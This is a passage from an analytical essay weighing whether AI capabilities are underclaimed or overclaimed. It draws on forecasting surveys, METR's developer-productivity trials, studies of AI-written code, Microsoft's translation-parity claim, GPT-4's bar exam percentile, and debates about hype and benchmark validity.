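| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
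| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected rapid progress were right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their biggest financial error was underestimating revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but correcting it wouldn't have eliminated the error. Epoch AI calculates that even a forecaster who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

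This result differs from that of the 2022 tournament partly because of who took part. The survey organisers recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so their respondents already followed the subject and tended to expect rapid progress. By 2025 forecasters had also seen several years of surprises. The steady underestimates of 2021 and 2022 may therefore be more typical of that period, and of generalist forecasters, than of experts today.

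### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the error

Forecasts of record scores tend to miss by more when they are too low than when they are too high, because a record can't fall. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could turn out at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Even unbiased forecasters would produce a few large underestimates and many small overestimates. A fairer measure is the probability forecasters gave to the actual result. The superforecasters of 2022 did badly on that measure too, so this asymmetry can't explain their whole error.

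Benchmark scores can also rise faster than the models' usefulness. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code. In one METR trial, programmers took longer when they could use AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models succeeding on much shorter tasks in real work than METR's time-horizon chart suggests, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who rely on time horizons in their own forecasts, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon, if any, would let a company do without its programmers.

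So an expert who expected 14% on a programming benchmark and saw 33% may have misjudged models' programming ability much less than their benchmark score. The revenue figures limit this defence, because customers were paying nearly twice as much as even enthusiasts had expected. Revenue doesn't directly measure usefulness, since companies also pay for experiments that fail, but it is hard to explain the higher revenue by the tidiness of test questions.

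For an official, the most worrying miss in the 2025 survey was about weapons risk. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI read the reasons some forecasters gave and found that they had doubted whether a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

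## A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

A randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 provides some of the best-known evidence that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. Sixteen programmers did their usual work, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. The work took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected the tools to save them time and afterwards believed that the tools had done so.

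### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

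Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. The average job took two hours.

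Listing the jobs before the coin toss avoids a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or completed jobs. AI can raise both numbers without making anyone more productive, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one job into two.

Becker and colleagues measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

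so a negative number means that AI saved time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the jobs in the AI group being slightly harder by the developers' own estimates. In a later update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The slowdown might therefore have been very small, but even that would be far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

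### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

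The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about how much AI would help, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complicated, and the tools were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Outdated models were an unlikely cause. Lack of practice was harder to judge. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though this doesn't show what several months of practice would do.

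Becker and colleagues wrote that their result didn't imply that AI was useless in other realistic settings, or that future models wouldn't speed up these same developers. They thought people starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might save a lot of time with AI. They also couldn't completely rule out that the experiment itself had affected the result, and noted that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to take part.

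An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They too warned that the figure might not hold for other tools or later dates.

METR also had AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, work alone on 18 real tasks from two large projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Their code often did what it was supposed to do, but it couldn't easily be used as it stood because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. A benchmark that only checks whether code runs correctly would have missed these faults.

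### "I told you so"

METR expected people to read too much into the slowdown. In an article about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", a conclusion that had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. But the staff decided that leaving out the slowdown would not do justice to something they had measured. The slowdown also seemed to conflict with METR's own research on time horizons, and many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and that the world was unprepared. If they were wrong, hiding the slowdown would have misled people. So the staff put it in the title, with as much context as would fit.

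Some people repeated the trial's result without its context. A blog post that borrows the trial's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reports "plenty of 'I told you so'" when the trial came out, though the result contradicted the writer's own month of programming with AI. In *Nobody Will Work Without AI Now. Nobody Can Estimate Anything Either*, Bachel and Malina recall engineers coming to meetups to tell them research had proved that AI was slowing the engineers down. Bachel and Malina think the engineers were right about the research. But METR had measured 16 other people on projects those people knew unusually well, so the trial didn't prove that AI was slowing down the engineers at the meetups. These recollections from people in the software business don't show how common the mistake was.

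### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, this time paying them $50 an hour. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows that AI saved time.

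The larger problem was who took part and what they worked on. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although the lower pay probably deterred some too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

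Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours each without AI and 5% less with it, and AI cuts the tenth from 20 hours to two. AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer keeps the long job out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

Working hours also became difficult to count, because developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and some worked on another task while an agent was running. One participant never finished any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. In February 2026 METR called the new data unreliable and said it was redesigning the study. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

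Some people then made the opposite mistake and presented the follow-up study as proof of an 18% boost. A blogger corrected their posts in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

METR has tried other methods, which give larger but less reliable estimates. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its technical staff completed jobs between 1.5 and 13 times faster with Claude Code, but says their real gain in productivity was probably much lower. A person may use AI to build something in an hour that would otherwise have taken a day, but that they would never have spent a day on.

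To allow for this, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers that spring how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR sees reasons to doubt such large gains. One is that developers in its own trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, which is simpler to estimate than value, by 39 percentage points.

### What happened to the extra code

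Company records don't depend on people's impressions, though they have other problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

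The company met its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, merged pull requests per engineer had risen to 2.31 times their level in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

Even this figure is uncertain, because nobody assigned the tools at random. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months.

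This may partly explain METR's result, since its developers had much less practice. The age of the code may matter too, since METR's developers worked on old, large projects. At the company, AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. The estimated gain in older projects was significantly lower, at 12%, which is too small to distinguish from no gain.

Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes grew more than routine changes did. But reviewers couldn't keep up. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring but wouldn't capture damage that takes longer to appear. He and colleagues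 treat their estimates as an upper bound, because the company placed no limit on its engineers' use of AI and was keen for them to use it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and counted commits, the batches of changes programmers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

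Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people have to do something with the code at each stage, such as review it or prepare a release. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage, with equal weight on both, the model becomes

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and Y is what comes out. All three start at 1. If X rises by 180% to 2.8 and people do no more than before, Y rises only to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, it would never exceed 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a very capable tool can have a modest effect on finished work.

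More apps did appear in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase in any of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which could have improved.

### AI as a normal technology

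The gap between writing code and changing what people use is central to "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. New methods and abilities, such as language models, come first, followed by products built on them, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then start using the products, for instance to make simple apps, and finally people and institutions adapt.

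Each stage has its own obstacles, and the later stages usually take longer. A company can install a code editor in an afternoon, but it may need years to change how it reviews code, whom it hires and who is responsible for mistakes. Someone can therefore believe that models program very well and still doubt that they will change the economy soon. This is a better reason for doubt than the 19% slowdown, because it still applies if models improve.

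It also means that a disappointing model isn't evidence for the thesis. According to the summary in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood the thesis. Their scepticism doesn't require underclaiming, although someone who hears only the word "normal" might think they mean the systems are weak.

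People who expect faster change doubt that the obstacles will last. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a continuation of past technologies.

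Their case depends on what happens when AI can also do the remaining human work. In Demirer and colleagues' model, output stalls because human effort stays fixed. If AI could also review the code, prepare the release and do whatever job came next, that limit would disappear. The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support for this. As review became a bottleneck, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The bottleneck moved within months, though partly because people checked less, and nobody yet knows what problems that will cause.

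In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* writers set out their shared views in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and that if such systems arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal.

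Both sides thought it possible that AI would outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a model could fix every programming problem in a test and still be unable to replace a programmer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and practical ability but treats it as smaller. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

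They both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful because models have since begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. The policies they agree on depend less on dates, so an official could act on them without deciding which side is right about the 2030s. Both sides want AI companies to disclose more and accept independent audits, and governments to employ people who can follow the technology.

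### What the developers couldn't see

Bowman's argument about credibility assumes that a firm can tell whether its system works. The developers in METR's trial couldn't tell whether the tools made them faster. They had just finished the jobs and knew the projects well, yet they believed the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. They were reasonable judges of their work in general, since their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they did each job only once, either with the tools or without them, so they never saw how long the same job would have taken under the other condition.

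The firm in Bowman's story has the same difficulty with job applications. It can see who is on the shortlist, but not how the people it rejected would have done. A researcher who says the system is worse than the old method may be right, but the firm may still stop listening to her because its own experience suggests otherwise.

Someone who told METR's participants in June 2025 that AI was slowing them down would have been correct, but most of them wouldn't have believed it. This weakens Bowman's second premise, because researchers can lose a firm's trust without underclaiming, even when their reports are accurate.

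The premise is more plausible where failure is easy to see. A programmer can tell whether a game runs, and will reasonably lose patience with an expert who insists that no language model could have repaired it. It is harder to judge whether a tool saves time overall or selects the right people. Operators most need outside measurements in those cases, but may also be least willing to accept them.

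### The same figure a year later

When METR published the trial in July 2025, the tools it tested were only months old, which is unusually recent for published research on language models. The figure became misleading when people applied it to newer tools. By early 2026, developers had better models and were handing whole jobs to agents, and many had months of practice.

Careful researchers make this mistake too. In May 2026, Demirer and colleagues cited the 19% slowdown as evidence about "more recent agentic tools", although METR's developers had mostly used an editor with models from early 2025. Demirer and colleagues called the evidence limited and mixed, but a reader who took only that sentence from their paper would get an outdated picture of the tools. It also doesn't match their own finding that newer agents greatly increased the amount of code people wrote.

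The developers' misjudgement may be a more lasting finding than the slowdown, as METR thought at the time. Even with a better model, developers can't see how long a job would have taken without it. The size of their error is specific to 2025, though. If the tools now save time, developers who say they feel faster may be exaggerating a real gain.

AI could still be slowing down some experts when they work on old code. The new participants in METR's second trial saved little time on average, and the company's developers gained little on its older projects. Another trial could settle the question, but METR would first have to find enough programmers willing to work without AI.

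## Overstated results and the replies of hype critics

The programmers in METR's trial overestimated tools they had just used. AI developers have also publicly overestimated their own systems. Outside researchers re-examined two such cases, Microsoft's 2018 claim about translation and OpenAI's 2023 claim about the bar exam. Critics of hype can point to cases like these when accused of playing AI down, and they have several other replies. Some of these replies weaken the underclaiming objection, but others show only that overclaiming also happens, which Bowman never denied.

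### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft (2018) announced a "historic milestone", saying its researchers had matched human performance in translating news from Chinese to English. In the same announcement, the researchers cautioned that translation was not a solved problem and that they had not yet tested the system on real-time news.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity narrowly, as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of a system's translations and their ratings of human ones. Bilingual crowdworkers read one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the human translations averaged 68.5.

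The problem with this test was which sentences the raters saw and how they saw them. Almost any two sets of translations would pass with too few ratings, but there were enough here to separate the human translations from a slightly worse set that scored 67.3.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that many machine translation errors can't be seen in isolated sentences. They asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine translation, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article. One group judged which version conveyed the Chinese text more accurately, and another judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

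| Judgement | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the first row is consistent with parity, since chance could explain the machine's small lead there. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Any of these names might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but someone reading the whole article would think it was about three different apps.

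In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found a second problem. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test were originally written in English. The organisers of a translation conference had them translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which probably made the test easier.

Toral and colleagues asked five people, two of them professional translators, to rank translations by Microsoft's system, a human and Google Translate. The evaluators saw the sentences in their original order. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored 1.94, Microsoft's system 1.20 and Google Translate −3.14, where a higher score means winning more comparisons. The human lead over Microsoft was statistically significant. On articles originally written in English, Microsoft's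 system scored slightly higher than the human translations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. When they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowdworkers had rated the human translations significantly higher, so the claim failed by Microsoft's own definition. Some of the human translations were also poor. One, about a library, included the phrase "Take a look of the astounding architecture". Toral and colleagues acknowledge that five evaluators and one language direction are a narrow basis, but Läubli and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different translators.

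A publisher who believed the headline might have stopped paying someone to check translated articles, and then nobody would have noticed when a translation called the same app by different names. The headline could also mislead people about the product they could use. In Microsoft's own test, the version of Microsoft Translator online in October 2017 scored 56.0, 13 points below the research system, so someone who read the news and opened the product may have got a much weaker translation than the research system's.

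Both corrections appeared within five months, and they were possible because Microsoft had released its translations and ratings.

### GPT-4 and the top 10% of lawyers

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". ABA Journal reported the result to lawyers in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) asked which test takers OpenAI had compared the model with.

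GPT-4's reported score on the bar exam was 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its percentile figure. Martínez found that 298 was close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the July chart, 298 was at about the 68th percentile.

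Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates and with those who passed. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve, derived an average of 287.6 for first-time candidates from official figures, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On these assumptions, about 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who pass, the share scoring below GPT-4 is therefore

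(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed, but his tables and the arithmetic give the 45th.)

The essay marks may also have been too generous. The researchers who ran the simulated exam graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, which doesn't publish their marks. If GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer, its essays would fall below the 5th percentile of people who passed, though it would still have passed the exam comfortably.

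The multiple-choice result held up better. Martínez ran the questions 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original researchers' result. When he added worked examples to the prompt, it got 79.5%, which would raise its score by about six points. So OpenAI overstated how GPT-4 ranked against people, but the reported multiple-choice score was slightly lower than the model could achieve with better prompting.

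Martínez worries that the "top 10%" claim could lead people to represent themselves in court with GPT-4's help, or lead lawyers to give it work it couldn't do. He doesn't report any cases of this, but the danger is easy to see. Someone who hears "top 10%" would expect a better lawyer than most, yet about 85% of the people who passed the exam probably wrote better essays than GPT-4 did. Martínez also doubts that the exam measures legal skill very well, even in people.

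His correction is now out of date too. Citing the 15th percentile to show what AI can do in law today would repeat the mistake Bowman found in citations of the 2017 reading test.

Both cases support Bowman's claim that researchers can fight hype without underclaiming, and he uses the translation paper as his own example of hype. Toral and colleagues corrected Microsoft with a better test and still called its system a notable improvement on the translation software then in use. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, up from the 2nd for its predecessor, and called that improvement impressive.

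### Doubt as the safer default

Critics can reply that hype is better funded and reaches more people than doubt does. Microsoft's press office announced human parity, while the corrections appeared in research papers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the percentile OpenAI reported soon after the launch, but Martínez's article came out in a specialist journal the following year. If most of the errors that reach the public are exaggerations, a researcher might do less harm by erring toward understatement.

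This is a good reason to make sellers prove their claims. A hospital should treat an untested diagnostic system as unproven, however confidently the seller markets it. But saying that nobody has shown a system to work is different from saying that it doesn't work, and only the second statement can underclaim. The hospital can reject the product because it is unproven, without claiming that it doesn't work.

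Whether doubt is safe also depends on the decision. A school that doubts the value of an AI tutor and doesn't buy it will lose little if the tutor turns out to be merely decent. A school that doubts whether a model can write essays, and keeps marking essays done at home, may end up grading work its students didn't do. The reply supports caution about buying AI, but it doesn't refute the premise that underclaiming leaves policy unprepared, or the premise about credibility. Critics who can't match a company's publicity depend more on being trusted, so a false claim may harm them more.

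### Systems that don't work

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use his case to argue that scholars and officials often debate the ethics of an AI system without first asking whether it works. For example, audits of hiring software mainly check that it selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, and rarely check whether it can identify good workers.

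Raji and colleagues think that asking this first would protect people better. If a product works, officials have to weigh its benefits against its harms. If it doesn't, there is little to weigh, and failure is often easier to measure than unfairness. From a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the causes into four groups:

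- The task was impossible, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- The developers made mistakes in designing or building the system, or left out safety features.
- The system failed after release, for instance because conditions changed or someone attacked it.
- The vendor exaggerated or misdescribed what the system could do.

This reply weakens Bowman's example of the résumé screener, which assumes the software is effective. If the software does no better than a lottery, a researcher who says it doesn't work isn't underclaiming, even if the firm stops trusting her.

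The 283 cases can't show how often this happens, because Raji and colleagues selected them for having failed. Many involve systems that aren't language models, such as facial recognition and fraud detection. MIDAS's failures are a reason to test a system before relying on it, but they don't show that a given language model can't do a given task.

Raji and colleagues also criticise people who warn about advanced AI. They call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because it assumes that the industry can get AI to carry out any goal the industry sets. They are right that a system has to work to some extent before anyone needs to fear that it will work too well. But "premature" is a forecast, and it has proved less accurate than their case studies. Models now repair software by themselves and have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.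 An official who relied on that forecast in 2022 might have delayed preparations that take years, which is the kind of harm Bowman had in mind.

One can take both kinds of failure seriously. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the four groups in a discussion of products that don't do what people expect. It warns that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of such risks.

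### Warnings that double as advertising

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel argues that critics often exaggerate the power of the technology they criticise, which makes the danger and their criticism look more important. He calls this "criti-hype". Raji and colleagues summarise one of his examples, in which disinformation researchers accept companies' boasts that recommendation software can control what people buy or how they vote. They add the case of Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for claiming to target voters by personality. Anyone who warned that its software could steer elections was repeating the firm's sales pitch, and the software turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning personality scores.

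Hype critics can answer the underclaiming objection by arguing that people who urge the public to prepare for powerful AI are helping companies sell it. That may be so, but a warning can help sales and still be true. A measurement of how well Cambridge Analytica's software worked discredited the claims about the company, and the same sort of measurement could have confirmed them.

Rejecting every warning that makes AI look powerful would also rule out good warnings, such as the one about term papers in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Raji and colleagues allow for this by describing concerns about misinformation from language models as "credible threats", but they complain that people who raise these concerns tend to ignore what the models can't do.

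Criti-hype is therefore a form of overclaiming that critics are prone to. It doesn't refute any of the objection's premises, but it gives people who accept the objection a reason to check their own warnings as carefully as a company's press release.

### Whether future risks crowd out present ones

A related reply is that talk of powerful future AI distracts people from the harm that existing systems do. If that is true, Bowman's remedy has a drawback he left out, because experts who stress AI's rapid progress and its possible consequences would draw attention away from the biased software he also wants to fix.

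Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this in experiments in 2025. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read or heard about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems in public debate had not fallen as discussion of existential risk grew, and in some cases had risen.

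These findings count against the idea that worrying about one danger leaves a person with less worry for another. They are weaker evidence about institutions. A person can take on a new concern with little effect on the others, but a regulator with ten inspectors that sends three of them to study future models has seven left for hiring software. The 2026 review makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. A trend over time also can't rule out that attention to present harms would have risen even faster without the talk of catastrophe.

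The distraction argument could still weaken the premise that underclaiming does too much harm, if someone showed that budgets or inspections had shifted. The evidence from individuals suggests the opposite. Even if budgets had shifted, the remedy would be to argue for more inspectors, because denying that models have improved would mislead the people who set the budget.

### What a benchmark score measures

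Bowman relies heavily on benchmark scores to show that researchers have underestimated models. A critic might reply that if benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the abilities they are said to measure, then nobody knows what the scores mean and claims about rising capability are empty.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make the best-known version of this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum that the Muppet Grover visits in a children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but it has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. One of their examples is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which Bowman helped create. They argue that such benchmarks consist largely of tasks that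 were easy to obtain and that no theory of language connects. A high score therefore shows that a model does well on those tasks, but not that it understands language in general.

These critics don't deny that benchmarks are useful, so they don't say that talk of capability is meaningless. Bowman accepts part of their criticism, writing in his paper that better benchmarks alone are unlikely to be enough.

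Researchers can also test validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several checks, including whether a test covers all the important parts of an ability and whether its results agree with those of similar tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how correlations between benchmarks can help. In the simplest kind of model,

s_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

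where s_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j, θ_i is the model's underlying ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else that affects the score.

Suppose that two mathematics benchmarks have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 would mean that ability explains the whole score. If nothing else connects them, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other things. If they correlate just as strongly with reading tests, they probably measure something broader than mathematics. However, if the answers to several benchmarks have leaked into the training data, their scores may rise together even though no ability has improved.

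Poor validity undermines bad scores as well as good ones. If the Winograd puzzles don't measure common sense, then BERT's failure on them is as poor a guide to common sense as DeBERTa's 96%. Similarly, someone who dismisses the 90th percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4 because the bar exam is a poor test of a lawyer can't then cite the 15th percentile to show that GPT-4 would make a bad one. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid general claims about capability, including pessimistic ones.

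Raji and colleagues prefer benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, such as machine translation. Microsoft's test shows that even a benchmark for such a task can have a validity problem, because its raters saw only sentences, whereas people read articles. The researchers who noticed this tested whole articles and got a more useful result, rather than concluding that translation quality is meaningless.

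### Who benefits from the objection

Companies that sell language models gain when people believe the models are powerful, so critics can fairly ask who is making the underclaiming objection. Bowman wrote his paper as an academic, but by 2023 he was on sabbatical at Anthropic. In the paper, he thanks Apple, the US National Science Foundation, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt for funding. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

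These connections are a reason to check Bowman's claims, especially his choice of examples, since he could have picked the few papers that suited him, but they can't show that the claims are false. Anyone can look up the 2017 reading test and see that later papers describe old systems as current ones. People without a product to sell, including the journalist Kelsey Piper, make similar complaints.

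Readers have good reason to give a company's interest more weight when outsiders can't test the capability it reports. Microsoft had an obvious interest in announcing human parity, but it released its data, and other researchers soon showed where the claim went wrong. OpenAI published a percentile without explaining how it calculated the figure, so Martínez had to work out where it might have come from.

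Some of the researchers whose work Bowman discusses could respond before he published. He thanks Tal Linzen, whose 2020 paper is his main example of an outdated citation, for comments on a draft. He also credits conversations with Robin Jia, who co-wrote the 2017 reading study, and with Deborah Raji. Their help makes it less likely that he badly misread their work, though they may not have agreed with him.

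## Cyber capability and whether governments were unprepared

Microsoft released its translations, so anyone could rate them again. Outsiders can rarely check a claim about hacking this way, because the company making it usually has the only records. But if a government waits for better evidence, someone may attack a hospital in the meantime.

Cyber capability is a difficult but useful test of the premise that underclaiming leaves governments unprepared. From August 2025, prominent people publicly doubted that models were still improving much, or that they were very dangerous, while a British government institute measured what the models could do. Several government decisions also have known dates, so we can tell whether they came before or after the doubts.

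### After GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. On 9 August David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was rejecting the forecast that one company's model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become superintelligent. According to the text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were becoming more specialised. He also wrote that he wasn't denying progress. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the situation could change.

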